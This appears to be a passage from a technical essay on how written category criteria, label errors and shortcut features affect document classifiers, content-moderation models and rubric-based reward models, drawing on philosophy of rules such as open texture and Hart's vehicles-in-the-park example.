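The test pages include 54 of the placeholders. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 placeholders as advertisements, including the 11 that had other labels. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers often disagreed on unfamiliar photographs, which showed that the training data had left those cases open. Comparing Larson and Leach's classifiers would not have revealed any uncertainty about the placeholders, because all 45 had learned the same accidental pattern in how the pages were catalogued.

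More accurate classifiers reproduced more of the labelling errors. LayoutLMv3, which reads a page's words, their positions and its image, was the most accurate model that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels. On the 1,166 test pages that later received a different label, it gave the old label 76% of the time and the corrected one 16%. A simple linear classifier that used only the words gave the old label 57% of the time and the corrected one 35%. Correcting the test labels without retraining lowered the accuracy of only the two most accurate models. A model that scores 98.8% on the original test must reproduce nearly nine tenths of the erroneous labels, because it disagrees with only 1.2% of the original labels.

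A model can use other clues to reproduce a label that a page's content does not support. About 92% of the pages have an identification code that the parties stamped on them during the litigation. A classifier given only features of the code, such as its position and digits, reaches 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. Perhaps the companies kept similar documents in the same files and numbered them together.

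The image classifiers relied most on the codes when a page's content gave little guidance about its label. Erasing the codes lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points on test pages that the review marked unknown, mixed or unsure, but by only 2 to 4 points on the remaining test pages. No criterion connected the pages in the first group to their labels, so the classifiers had learned to use each page's place in the archive.

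Memorisation also helps the models, since 35% of the test pages have a near-copy among the training pages. Larson and Leach retrained LayoutLMv3 on corrected labels and pages without codes, then tested it on corrected pages with no codes and no detected near-copies. It scored 96.5%, compared with 94.8% under the original conditions. That figure also depends on the software that converts page images into text. In a separate comparison of two such programs, the choice of program changed the accuracy of four models by 4 to 8 points.

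The missing criteria also misled researchers studying unfamiliar inputs. In 2023, Gu and colleagues used receipts as examples of documents outside the 16 categories, and in 2025 Sheikh and colleagues used business cards. Under the audit's criteria, receipts belong to "budget" and business cards to "resume". A classifier that confidently labelled a receipt "budget" would have been right, but its confidence would have counted as a failure in the test. Neither team could have looked this up, because in 2015 nobody had published what the categories contained.

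### Accuracy on pages from new sources

In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) released the first test pages for these categories that came from outside the tobacco archive. The 1,002 pages come from a public document repository and web searches. Most are recent and were created on a computer. They belong to 12 of the 16 categories, so the set tests covariate shift.

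Larson and Leach used this set to compare models trained on the original data with models trained on corrected data. To make the corrected data, they fixed the wrong labels and removed the unknown, mixed and unsure pages. They also tested zero-shot models, which choose among the category names without any training on RVL-CDIP.

| Model | Input | Tobacco pages, original labels | New pages, trained on original labels | New pages, trained on corrected labels |
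|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Image | 90.9% | 66.6% | 78.1% |
| DiT | Image | 92.8% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| RoBERTa | Text | 92.5% | 88.8% | 92.5% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, layout and image | 94.8% | 83.7% | 97.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (zero-shot) | Image | 54.0% | 93.1% (no training on RVL-CDIP) | – |
| Jev 1.13 (zero-shot) | Image | 72.1% | 95.4% (no training on RVL-CDIP) | – |

Correcting the labels improved every retrained model's score on the new pages, by 1.1 to 15.7 points. Image classifiers gained at least 10 points there but at most 4 on the tobacco pages, so the usual test greatly understated the harm from labelling errors. After the correction, these classifiers still did much worse on the new pages than on the tobacco pages, so labelling errors accounted for only part of their difficulty with the new pages.

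The zero-shot models show the opposite pattern. SigLIP 2, which matches images to captions, classified barely half of the tobacco pages correctly but 93% of the new ones. A model can't infer from the name "budget" that the category includes checks, or from "resume" that it includes business cards. The new test set is also easier because the team admitted only unambiguous examples of each category. The 93% therefore shows that the names are enough for clear cases, but it is little evidence about borderline ones.

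Almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from the handwritten category, which has 176 of the new pages. Three copies of the model trained on the original labels classified between 16% and 31% of these pages correctly and mislabelled most of the rest as letters, memos, presentations or scientific reports. After training on the corrected labels, the copies classified 93% correctly.

Reliance on identification codes can explain only a small part of the failure. LayoutLMv3 could have learned to recognise handwritten pages in the tobacco archive by their codes, since nearly every code on those pages begins with a 5 and sits in the same narrow strip at the right edge. But training on the original labels with the codes erased raised its accuracy on the new pages only from 83.7% to 85.6%.

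The precedence rule is a more likely explanation. A handwritten letter has the same kind of wording as any other letter, so a classifier has to detect the handwriting and give it priority. On tobacco pages it may be able to identify the category in other ways. An experiment with the linear text classifier supports this. Larson and Leach trained it on the corrected labels and added each page's word count and the share of its words that were handwritten. Its accuracy on the new handwritten pages rose from 66% to 94%. Its overall accuracy rose by 6.4 points on the new pages but only 1.2 on the tobacco pages, where information about the handwriting evidently made little difference.

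### Pages that belong to no category

Even with better criteria, the classifiers did not learn to abstain. The audit includes a second set of 2,915 pages that fit none of the 16 categories, such as court filings, sheet music and schedules. Larson and Leach measured whether a classifier's top softmax probability separates these pages from those it should classify. They used AUROC, the AUC described earlier, which here is how often a page that fits a category gets a higher top probability than a page that fits none.

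With the original labels, ResNet-50 scored 0.88 when the inside pages came from the tobacco archive, but 0.64 when they came from new sources. It had apparently learned to give high confidence to pages that look like old scans. The second figure is the relevant one for sorting present-day documents. Correcting the labels raised the score on new sources to 0.72 for ResNet-50, and from 0.83 to 0.92 for LayoutLMv3. SigLIP 2 also scored 0.92, without training on the collection.

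The improvement came from greater confidence on pages inside the categories. In a separate comparison of nine pairs of models, those trained on corrected labels were also more confident on pages outside the categories. For LayoutLMv3, the average top probability rose from 0.96 to 0.99 on inside pages and from 0.83 to 0.88 on outside pages. Correcting the labels had removed the unknown pages from training, so the models still saw no examples of pages they should decline to classify.

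A classifier can have an AUROC well above 0.8 and still be unusable as a filter. At a threshold that kept 95% of the new inside pages, the best of 13 models trained on the original labels also accepted 59.5% of the outside pages.

### Whose boundary the criteria record

Larson and Leach describe what each category contains and do not try to reconstruct what its makers intended. This is reasonable for a shared benchmark, since a rule that follows the majority preserves most of the existing labels. But following the majority is a poor way to decide what belongs in a category that somebody still uses. Suppose the shelter's night staff had sent nine of the last twelve wolfdogs to the dog wing because they mistook them for huskies. Following the majority would mean classifying wolfdogs as dogs, but the managers would have no reason to adopt the night staff's mistake as a rule. The owners of a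 category can use the counts to find out which questions need an answer, then answer them on other grounds.

The gains on new pages may partly reflect models learning one team's conventions from the corrected labels, because the same team wrote the criteria, corrected the training labels and labelled the new pages. The restriction to unambiguous pages limits this effect. SigLIP 2 had no access to the team's labels but agreed with 93% of them, which also suggests the effect is limited. But giving "handwritten" precedence over "letter" is a convention, and almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from handwritten pages. A stronger test would have a second group label new pages from the published criteria alone.

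### A template

The audit's criteria describe each category and note its boundaries. The table puts the same information for "budget" under five headings, which makes gaps easier to see. The audit lists only kinds of document for this category, so the table's one-line definition is an addition.

| Part | What to write | Example: "budget" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What the members have in common | Financial reports and forecasts, and records of payments |
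| Inclusions | Every known sub-type, especially those the name does not suggest | Expense and sales reports, quotes, bank statements, receipts, checks |
| Exclusions | Similar items that do not belong, and where they go | Invoices, bills and account statements go to "invoice" |
| Precedence | Which category applies when an item fits two | A handwritten expense report is "handwritten" |
| Borderline examples | Real cases that caused doubt, with the label and the reason | A check is "budget", because checks were more common there than in "invoice" |

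Filling in the table reveals an ambiguity in the audit's text. It assigns "bank statements" to "budget" and "account statements" to "invoice", but a bank account statement fits both descriptions. Deciding which category one real example belongs to would resolve this. The full set of criteria also needs an instruction for items that fit no category, which made up 5.2% of RVL-CDIP.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, use a similar format for moderating online text. Their small language model takes written criteria and a post, and outputs whether the post falls under the criteria. Each set of criteria has a definition of the kind of harm, inclusions, exclusions and borderline examples. It has no precedence rules, which a classifier needs when it must choose one of several labels, because each set covers one category and the answer is always yes or no. Chakrabarti and colleagues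 also avoid criteria that require information from outside the post, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended. The same restriction would help anyone writing criteria for a classifier that sees only a photograph or a single page.

They test a draft by having a language model paraphrase it and an automated system label the same posts under each version. People then review only the posts whose labels differ, and revise the draft where its wording caused the difference. They repeat this until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if each version flags most of the posts the other flags. It does not correct for chance agreement as kappa does, so it is not comparable with the audit's kappa of 0.74.

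The rewording test finds ambiguous phrases with little effort, but it can miss an omission that both versions share. If neither version mentions business cards, the system may put them in the same category both times, and no person will review the case. Reading a sample from every category, as Larson and Leach did at the start, reveals the business cards, so it makes sense to do that before testing the wording.

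## Whether written criteria settle new cases

Suppose the shelter's managers have now written down that wolfdogs go to the dog wing and foxes go to a wildlife centre. Then somebody brings in a cross between a dog and a fox. The written criteria have rules for dogs and foxes, but not for the cross. The managers can add one, but they may wonder whether they could ever add enough rules to cover every new case.

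### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann argued in "Verifiability" (1945) that written criteria could not settle every new case. As Shapiro and Roberts state his idea in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann's example is an animal that looks, feels and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Past use of the word "cat" does not determine whether this animal is an extraordinary cat or a new species.

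Drafters can make a vague word more precise by agreeing on a boundary, such as calling a man "tall" from a height of 1.835 metres. This doesn't remove a word's open texture, because cases can still arise that nobody has thought of. "Gold" seemed exact in 1945, because chemists could identify the metal by its spectrum. Waismann asked what they would say about a substance that passed every test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Such cases often arise when an assumption behind a word fails. Shapiro and Roberts use the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of "mother". Speakers could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Medicine has since made it possible for these to be two different women, and the older use of the word doesn't determine which of them is the mother.

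Other philosophers, including Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, hold that a word like "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of familiar samples, so science can discover where the word's boundary lies. Shapiro and Roberts take no side, but point out that people also classify for other purposes. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Perhaps chemists could settle the case of the radioactive gold, but science can't determine whether a shelter accepts dog–fox crosses. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a different criticism, that Waismann does not clearly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. For example, if the staff can't tell whether an animal is a wolfdog because they don't know its ancestry, they need a DNA test rather than a better definition.

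Waismann's argument shows that drafters can never be certain their criteria are complete. It doesn't show that gaps are common, and Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, calls Waismann's examples extravagant. It also doesn't show that a new case is hard to settle once it turns up. According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers can decide the case, give the word a wider and a narrower sense, or coin a new term such as "gestational mother".

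### A rule against vehicles

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, applied a similar idea to law. His example is a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning, without which people could not communicate, and a penumbra of debatable cases that share some features with the standard case and lack others. In the penumbra, a judge can deduce what follows if an airplane is a vehicle, but cannot deduce whether to call it one, so somebody has to decide and take responsibility for the consequences.

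Hart also criticises a judge who picks out three features of an ordinary car (it normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself) and treats them as the definition of "vehicle" everywhere. This judge would ban electric toy cars from a park and admit bicycles and airplanes, whatever the park is for. A classifier that has learned the features of standard cases likewise applies them without regard to the rule's purpose. Hart preferred judges to choose openly in light of a rule's social aims.

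The American lawyer Lon Fuller denied that wording settles even the core cases. He took Hart to mean that interpreting a rule commonly means finding what individual words such as "vehicle" refer to. His counterexample is a working military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule covers it without consulting the rule's purpose. If he was right, written criteria should state a purpose as well as definitions. His example still leaves most cases easy, because the wording and the purpose usually agree. For instance, both exclude a delivery van that uses the park as a short cut.

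### Rules and their readers

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more radical doubt in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil learns to add two and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on. After 1,000 he continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is doing the same as before. The teacher can reword the instruction, but the pupil can misunderstand the new wording too.

Kripke developed the point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined somebody who has never added a number as large as 57 working out 68 + 57. Her past use of the word "plus" fits the answer 125, but it also fits 5, because she may have meant an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The problem has the same structure as that of the white cat, but it concerns the meaning of the instruction itself. A drafter can add a rule for reading the first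 rule, but the same doubt then applies to the added rule.

In practice, everybody answers 125. Wittgenstein thought that following a rule depends on training and shared practice, and on Kripke's reading, people count an answer as correct when it agrees with what their community would say. The argument shows that a text fixes labels only together with readers who have learned to apply it. Evidence from AI supports this. Clifford and colleagues studied lists of principles reconstructed from preference data. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reports that different executors of the same list agreed only 73% of the time.

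### What a text can still do

One reply to these arguments is that most cases fall in the core. A shelter that receives mainly ordinary cats and dogs can work for months with a one-line definition. The reply is weaker for a website whose users look for wording that the rules don't quite forbid.

The owners of a category can also settle a case by stipulation, as the shelter did with wolfdogs, without discovering whether a wolfdog is really a dog. Each stipulation settles one question but leaves unforeseen cases open, which was also Yudkowsky's worry about life support.

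A procedure can stand in for a complete definition. The managers could add this line: "If no rule covers an animal, the duty manager decides, and the decision stands until we change it." There is then a way to decide every case, including the dog–fox cross, but it works only if the reader notices that no rule covers the animal. A classifier that must output "cat" or "dog" cannot refer the case to the manager, and a model that guesses confidently never will.

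When a model has read the criteria and still gives a label that the criteria's owners reject, the fault may lie in the criteria or in the model. Asking several careful people to label the same case and point to the rule they used helps to tell which.

| Fault | Example | What human readers do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is silent | It has no rule for dog–fox crosses | They find no rule, or stretch different ones | The owners decide and add a rule |
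| The text conflicts with itself | Injured animals go to the clinic, foxes go to the wildlife centre, and a fox arrives injured | They point to different rules, each of which fits | The owners say which rule takes precedence |
| The model does not apply the text | Wolfdogs go to the dog wing, but the model sends one to the wildlife centre | They agree with one another and not with the model | Developers change the model or its prompt |

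A better model won't fix the first two faults, because it has no authority to choose the missing rule. The third will remain even if the criteria are drafted further.

### Instructions against examples

Developers can give a language model written criteria, past decisions or both. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared written criteria with past decisions on the social network Bluesky. The researchers collected 4,000 posts in four equal groups: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had flagged, unflagged posts that closely resembled flagged ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two researchers independently judged whether each post was safe and which harms it contained, and a third resolved disagreements. Agreement between the first two was high for this kind of judgement, with a kappa of 0.81.

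The written criteria consisted of definitions of the labels (242 words), the principles behind them (1,574 words), and detailed inclusions and exceptions (1,198 words). Bluesky does not publish its human moderators' rules, so the researchers gave the models a reconstruction of its criteria, taking the details from the company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels.

In the other method, the models saw ten flagged posts per label and ten safe posts. The researchers tried choosing the flagged posts at random, choosing those most typical of their label, and choosing those most similar to the post under review. The most typical posts worked best. The table gives F1 scores, measured against the researchers' labels.

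| Model | Random posts, full text | Random posts, typical examples | Similar to flagged posts, full text | Similar to flagged posts, typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The two methods were about equally accurate for these models, though other open models, such as Qwen's, did worse with examples. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 on the random posts. It flagged no safe posts there but missed most of the unsafe ones. Human reviewers judged only 2.7% of the 1,000 random posts unsafe, so a few posts can shift these scores noticeably. The difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is therefore not meaningful, though the gap between Gemini and Bluesky's system is too large to dismiss for this reason.

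Examples are much slower and more expensive to use, because the model has to process them with every post. Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts a minute with the full text and about 10 with typical examples, and Gemini cost 2.7 times as much with examples as with the text.

Giving the models the most similar past decisions, as a court would use precedents, made them perform worse. They flagged too many posts, often as "rude", probably because the examples were all violations and included no harmless posts that came close to breaking the rule. Borderline examples collected for written criteria should therefore include some from outside the category.

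The experiment also bears on Fuller's argument about purpose. Adding the principles behind the rules to the bare definitions improved several models' scores, but adding the detailed inclusions and exceptions improved every model's. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than people did. The details roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. But 95% to 96% of individual verdicts stayed the same whichever parts of the text the models were given. A model can evidently get most posts right from a general sense of what is harmful, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how closely it follows the text.

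### Which rules models cite

Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to justify their verdicts on the flagged posts by quoting the criteria, which contained 177 rules. Between them, the models never cited 40% of the rules. When they gave a post the same label, they cited much the same rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule. The correlation fell to 0.58 when they disagreed on the label.

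Some disagreements were traceable to the written criteria. Gemma often labelled a post "rude" and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labelled the same post safe and cited an exception. The criteria contained both provisions, and the models differed over which one applied. Another post crudely insulted Christ and the reader. Gemma labelled it "intolerance", citing the attack on religious feeling, while Qwen labelled it "rude", citing the language.

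Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better, but their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, they agreed on the better decision in just 40% of cases. This suggests a fault in the criteria, since people who knew the text well could not settle these cases either. When Gemma chose "sexual" and Qwen chose "porn", the researchers preferred Gemma's decision 89% of the time, which suggests that Qwen was misapplying a distinction that is in the text.

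The model may have reached its verdict in another way and still produced a plausible quotation to support it, so the citations are not firm evidence of how it decided. The reference labels are also limited, because the reviewers were not professional moderators and judged each post without the surrounding conversation, which matters a good deal when deciding whether a reply is rude.

### Whether the verdict follows the criterion

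Changing the criterion while keeping the post fixed tests more directly whether a model uses the written criterion. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) does this with three criteria. The appearance criterion prohibits prominent offensive wording. The intention criterion prohibits text whose author endorses or encourages harm, but allows quotation, criticism and reporting. The demonstration criterion prohibits text that contains usable methods or details for causing harm.

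Existing datasets combine such considerations into one label, so the researchers needed new labels. They had GPT-4.1, which was not shown the criteria, score each text from 0 to 10 on six properties, then calculated the labels from those scores with fixed formulas. Under the demonstration criterion, for example, a text is unsafe if its score for harmful subject matter exceeds 3 and its score for either procedural steps or vivid detail exceeds 4. A question about how to commit murder and get away with it is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the demonstration criterion, because it contains no method. Llama 3.1 classified it as unsafe under both.

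The main measure is the share of texts that a model labels correctly under both of two criteria. The researchers calculated it separately for texts that deserve the same label under both criteria and for texts that deserve different ones. A model that ignored the criterion could do very well on the first group but would score 0% on the second. A model that guessed each label by an independent coin flip would score 25% on either group. The table compares the intention and demonstration criteria on four datasets, and each cell gives the result for same-label texts first.

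| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% / 25% | 98% / 34% | 91% / 47% | 24% / 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% / 29% | 98% / 39% | 85% / 53% | 59% / 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% / 28% | 94% / 22% | 83% / 38% | 43% / 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% / 31% | 65% / 29% | 71% / 24% | 56% / 15% |

Only one of the 16 results for different-label texts is above 50%, although all four models had accuracies from 64% to 94% on the datasets' original combined labels.

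The models seemed better at separating appearance from intention. On Civil Comments, for instance, GPT-5.2 got both labels right on 74% of the texts where the two criteria disagree, but only 46% of those where they agree. Under the appearance criterion, the models flagged too much, including mild, joking and quoted language. Under the intention criterion, GPT-5.2 and Gemini missed most of the unsafe comments in this dataset. A model that flags too much under one criterion and too little under the other will often give a text two different labels, and sometimes both will be correct even though the model applied neither criterion carefully.

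The calculated labels could be wrong, so five people with research experience in language processing labelled 200 of the texts under all three criteria. Their majority verdict matched the calculated label in 82% of cases for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Errors in the labels could explain some of the failures, but probably not a success rate of 6% or 7%. The ToxicChat figures are the hardest to interpret, because the models did badly there even when both criteria gave the same label. Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.5, the newer models that Majumdar and colleagues used, so it is unclear whether those models still confuse intention with demonstration.

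### Models trained to read criteria

A developer can train a model so that it cannot succeed with only a general sense of harm. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a small moderation model, on what they call contradictory examples. They started with moderately strict criteria for a subject such as hate speech and wrote four variants, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they also made smaller changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups, which gave them about 15 to 25 sets of criteria for each of those subjects. They labelled the same posts under each set, so a post could be a violation in one training example and acceptable in the next. A model that learned only which posts look hateful would get many of these examples wrong.

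CoPE, a model with 9 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.91 on hate speech, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. On harassment, CoPE scored 0.73 and GPT-4o scored 0.30. Most of these tests used the developers' own data, with posts and versions of the criteria that they had kept out of training. On Ethos, an outside collection of hate speech, the two models tied at 0.84. The published scores are averages for each subject, so they don't show how often CoPE changes its verdict on a post when a change in the criteria requires it.

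CoPE's training also required criteria that were already clear, because otherwise the model could succeed by guessing what most people find offensive. The results therefore show how CoPE applies nearly complete criteria. They give little evidence about how it handles posts the criteria don't cover, for which it still outputs 0 or 1.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes with openly available weights, also reads criteria that the user supplies. Unlike CoPE, it writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. A reviewer can check which provision the reasoning relies on, although the caution about citations applies here too. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gave the model several sets of criteria at once, even the larger version got every label right for fewer than half of the posts. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples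 can still do better on a complex risk.

General moderation training does not teach a model to follow new criteria. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, a safety model with a fixed list of harms, on their random posts. Its F1 was 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's criteria, while the general-purpose model it came from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's criteria. Shieldstral's developers trained it to accept different criteria, but it scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its base model, because it flagged about a third of the random posts.

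### Counting disagreement in advance

Owners of a category would like to find gaps and conflicts before a classifier meets them. Dong and colleagues define the ambiguity of a text as the amount of disagreement about how it applies to particular cases. Their measure, DELTA, compares several alternative texts on the same subject. People can supply the cases and the judgements, but the researchers also built an automated version that works as follows:

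1. GPT-5 receives two of the texts and writes cases that, if possible, comply with one and violate the other. This directs the cases towards details on which the texts differ.
2. GPT-5 invents pairs of readers with opposed interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A language model expands each into a short description of that person's values and concerns.
3. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays each reader. It answers two questions about every text and case: does the text permit this, and does the text prohibit it?
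4. A reader who answers "permits" and "does not prohibit" gets a judgement of 1. The opposite answers give 0, and two identical answers give 0.5.
5. If x̄ is the average judgement of all readers on a case, the disagreement on that case is 4x̄(1 − x̄). The score of the text is the average over all cases.

The formula gives twice the probability that two randomly drawn reader verdicts conflict. It ranges from 0, when all readers give the same clear answer, to 1, when either verdict is equally likely. Suppose ten readers apply the rule "The dog wing admits dogs" to four arrivals.

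| Arrival | Answers | Average judgement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 10 say the rule admits it | 1 | 0 |
| Husky with one distant wolf ancestor | 9 say it admits it, 1 says it excludes it | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Wolfdog | 5 say it admits it, 5 say it excludes it | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dog–fox cross | All 10 say it neither admits nor excludes it | 0.5 | 1 |

The rule's score is the average, 0.59. The wolfdog and the dog–fox cross contribute equally, although readers disagree about one and all find the text silent on the other. Dong and colleagues show that the formula splits exactly into a part from undecided readers and a part from differences between readers, so the two cases can still be told apart. A drafter should also look at the raw answers, because a reader who says the text both permits and prohibits something gets the same 0.5 as one who says it does neither, but the first answer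 points to a conflict and the second to a gap.

To validate the automated version, the researchers wrote 20 alternative rules about speech at universities, from platitudes about a welcoming environment to a version of the legal test for incitement, and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, divided evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each rule. The rank correlation between the simulated readers' scores and the human scores was 0.48. Asking a language model to rate each rule's ambiguity directly worked much worse, as did counting abstract words.

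A second test used texts designed to mislead, half of which sounded clear but would divide readers. The simulated readers ranked that half as more ambiguous, while a language model rating the texts directly ranked them in almost the reverse order. Dong and colleagues built this set to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and they acknowledge that someone could build another that defeats their own method.

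A correlation of 0.48 on 20 rules in one field is enough to help a drafter decide which version people should examine first, but too weak to certify a text as clear. The scores also depend on the cases and readers chosen, so scores from different exercises cannot be compared. Because the validation used real controversies, it tested the simulated readers more than the generated cases, which may well miss situations that no drafter would have imagined.

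Dong and colleagues found no evidence that vague wording helps a divided group agree, although people sometimes defend it on those grounds. They studied four large online consultations, three about climate measures in Austria and one about ride-hailing in Taiwan. Statements with higher ambiguity scores did not attract broader support across opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, participants were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements, while opposition hardly changed. These are correlations, and other features of the statements may explain them. Still, the shelter's managers have no reason to expect a vague rule about wolfdogs to end their argument.

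### Written criteria as rewards

A reward model can also work from written criteria. A list of requirements can set the score at which a response becomes acceptable, which preferences between pairs of responses never do.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) breaks the desired behaviour into short statements that are true or false of a response, such as "it contains an apology" or "it judges the user". Rules specify which statements should be true for each kind of request. For example, a refusal to help with a crime should be brief and should not lecture. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities gives the response a score. The developers fit the weights so that ideal responses outrank flawed ones, then add this score to an ordinary reward model's score during training.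 In OpenAI's tests, the method achieved an F1 score of 97.1 for balancing safe behaviour against unnecessary refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) writes a separate list of criteria for each prompt. One version of the method scores a response by

score = (total weight of the criteria it meets) / (total weight of all the criteria).

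Suppose somebody asks the shelter's assistant whether a dog can eat grapes. The rubric gives 5 points for saying that grapes are poisonous to dogs, 3 for advising a call to the vet if the dog has eaten some, and 1 for answering in under 100 words. A longer response that meets the first two criteria scores 8/9, or 0.89. It would still score 0.89 if it also recommended a dangerous home remedy, because no criterion mentions remedies.

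In another version, developers give a language model the whole rubric and ask it for one overall score. The model may then mark the response down for the remedy, but the developers can no longer tell how much of the score comes from the rubric and how much from the model's own judgement.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the best version of the method did roughly 30% better, in relative terms, than direct ratings by a language model. HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics written by physicians, so the result shows that training on rubrics helps a model satisfy other rubrics. It is weaker evidence about qualities that no rubric lists.

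Later work tries to fill the gaps during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly compares responses from the current policy with those from a reference model and has a language model write new criteria for the differences it finds. This improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric. In the grape example, the comparison could reveal the home remedy only if one response recommended it and the other did not, because the new criteria are based on differences between the two.

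### Stress tests of model specifications

Some developers publish long documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their language models should behave. The many principles in these documents are more likely to conflict than a short set of criteria. Under OpenAI's specification, for example, models should assume that users have good intentions but should also limit help that could enable harm. Both provisions apply to a request that is probably innocent but would be dangerous if the user meant harm.

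*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Jifan Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compares how 12 leading models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to more than 300,000 generated requests, each of which forced a choice between two legitimate values. The researchers scored how strongly each response favoured either value and found that the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

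The researchers then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. All five models were 5 to 13 times as likely to violate it on requests where the models disagreed strongly as on other requests. A violation by one model might be a failure to apply the specification, but when all five violate it on the same request, it may contain provisions that no response could satisfy together. The models could also share a flaw from similar training.

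Three language models judged whether responses complied with the specification, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa of about 0.4). They sometimes disagreed because they interpreted the same passage differently, so the number of violations found depends partly on which judge is used.

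## Finding the cases on which equally good models disagree

Dong and colleagues' measure finds cases on which readers of the same text disagree, and developers can run a similar search on models. If several models fit the labelled data equally well but give a new photograph different labels, the data did not settle how to label it. Developers don't need to know the right label to run this test, so they can try it on any collection of unlabelled inputs before a model is put to use.

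### Answering only where every rule agrees

The test can be made exact when engineers can list the possible rules. Suppose the shelter's staff assign animals to small or large kennels by weight but have never written down the cut-off. The engineers consider five cut-offs and have two labelled examples, an 8 kg animal in a small kennel and a 22 kg animal in a large one.

| "Large" for animals over | 8 kg (labelled small) | 22 kg (labelled large) | 3 kg | 12 kg | 18 kg | 60 kg |
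|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | large: discard | large | | | | |
| 10 kg | small | large | small | large | large | large |
| 15 kg | small | large | small | small | large | large |
| 20 kg | small | large | small | small | small | large |
| 25 kg | small | small: discard | | | | |
| **Output** | | | small | abstain | abstain | large |

The engineers discard every rule that contradicts a label. The classifier then gives a label where all the remaining rules agree and abstains elsewhere.

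If the staff's real cut-off is one of the five and the labels are correct, this classifier never makes a mistake. The real cut-off fits every label, so the engineers never discard it, and when all the remaining cut-offs give the same answer, that answer is correct. No other method with the same guarantee can answer more often, because this classifier abstains only when the remaining cut-offs disagree, and any of them could be the real one.

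The 60 kg animal has a settled label even though it is nearly three times as heavy as any labelled animal. Training leaves the label of the 12 kg animal unsettled, although its weight is between the two labelled weights. How unfamiliar an input looks therefore does not always show whether its label is settled.

The guarantee reduces coverage, the share of inputs that receive a label. If the engineers allowed every possible rule, the remaining rules would split evenly on every new input, as Ebtekar and colleagues proved, and the classifier would abstain on all of them. A shorter list gives more coverage but may omit the true rule. If the staff go by height and the list omits that rule, the classifier will assign a tall, starved 9 kg dog to a small kennel with no sign of the error.

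Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed this kind of classifier in 2010. Suppose the list has R rules, and the m labelled examples come from the same source as the new inputs. Except with probability δ, the classifier then abstains on at most

(R ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of new inputs. With five rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, that is 0.65%. The bound does not cover inputs from another source, where the classifier may abstain on everything.

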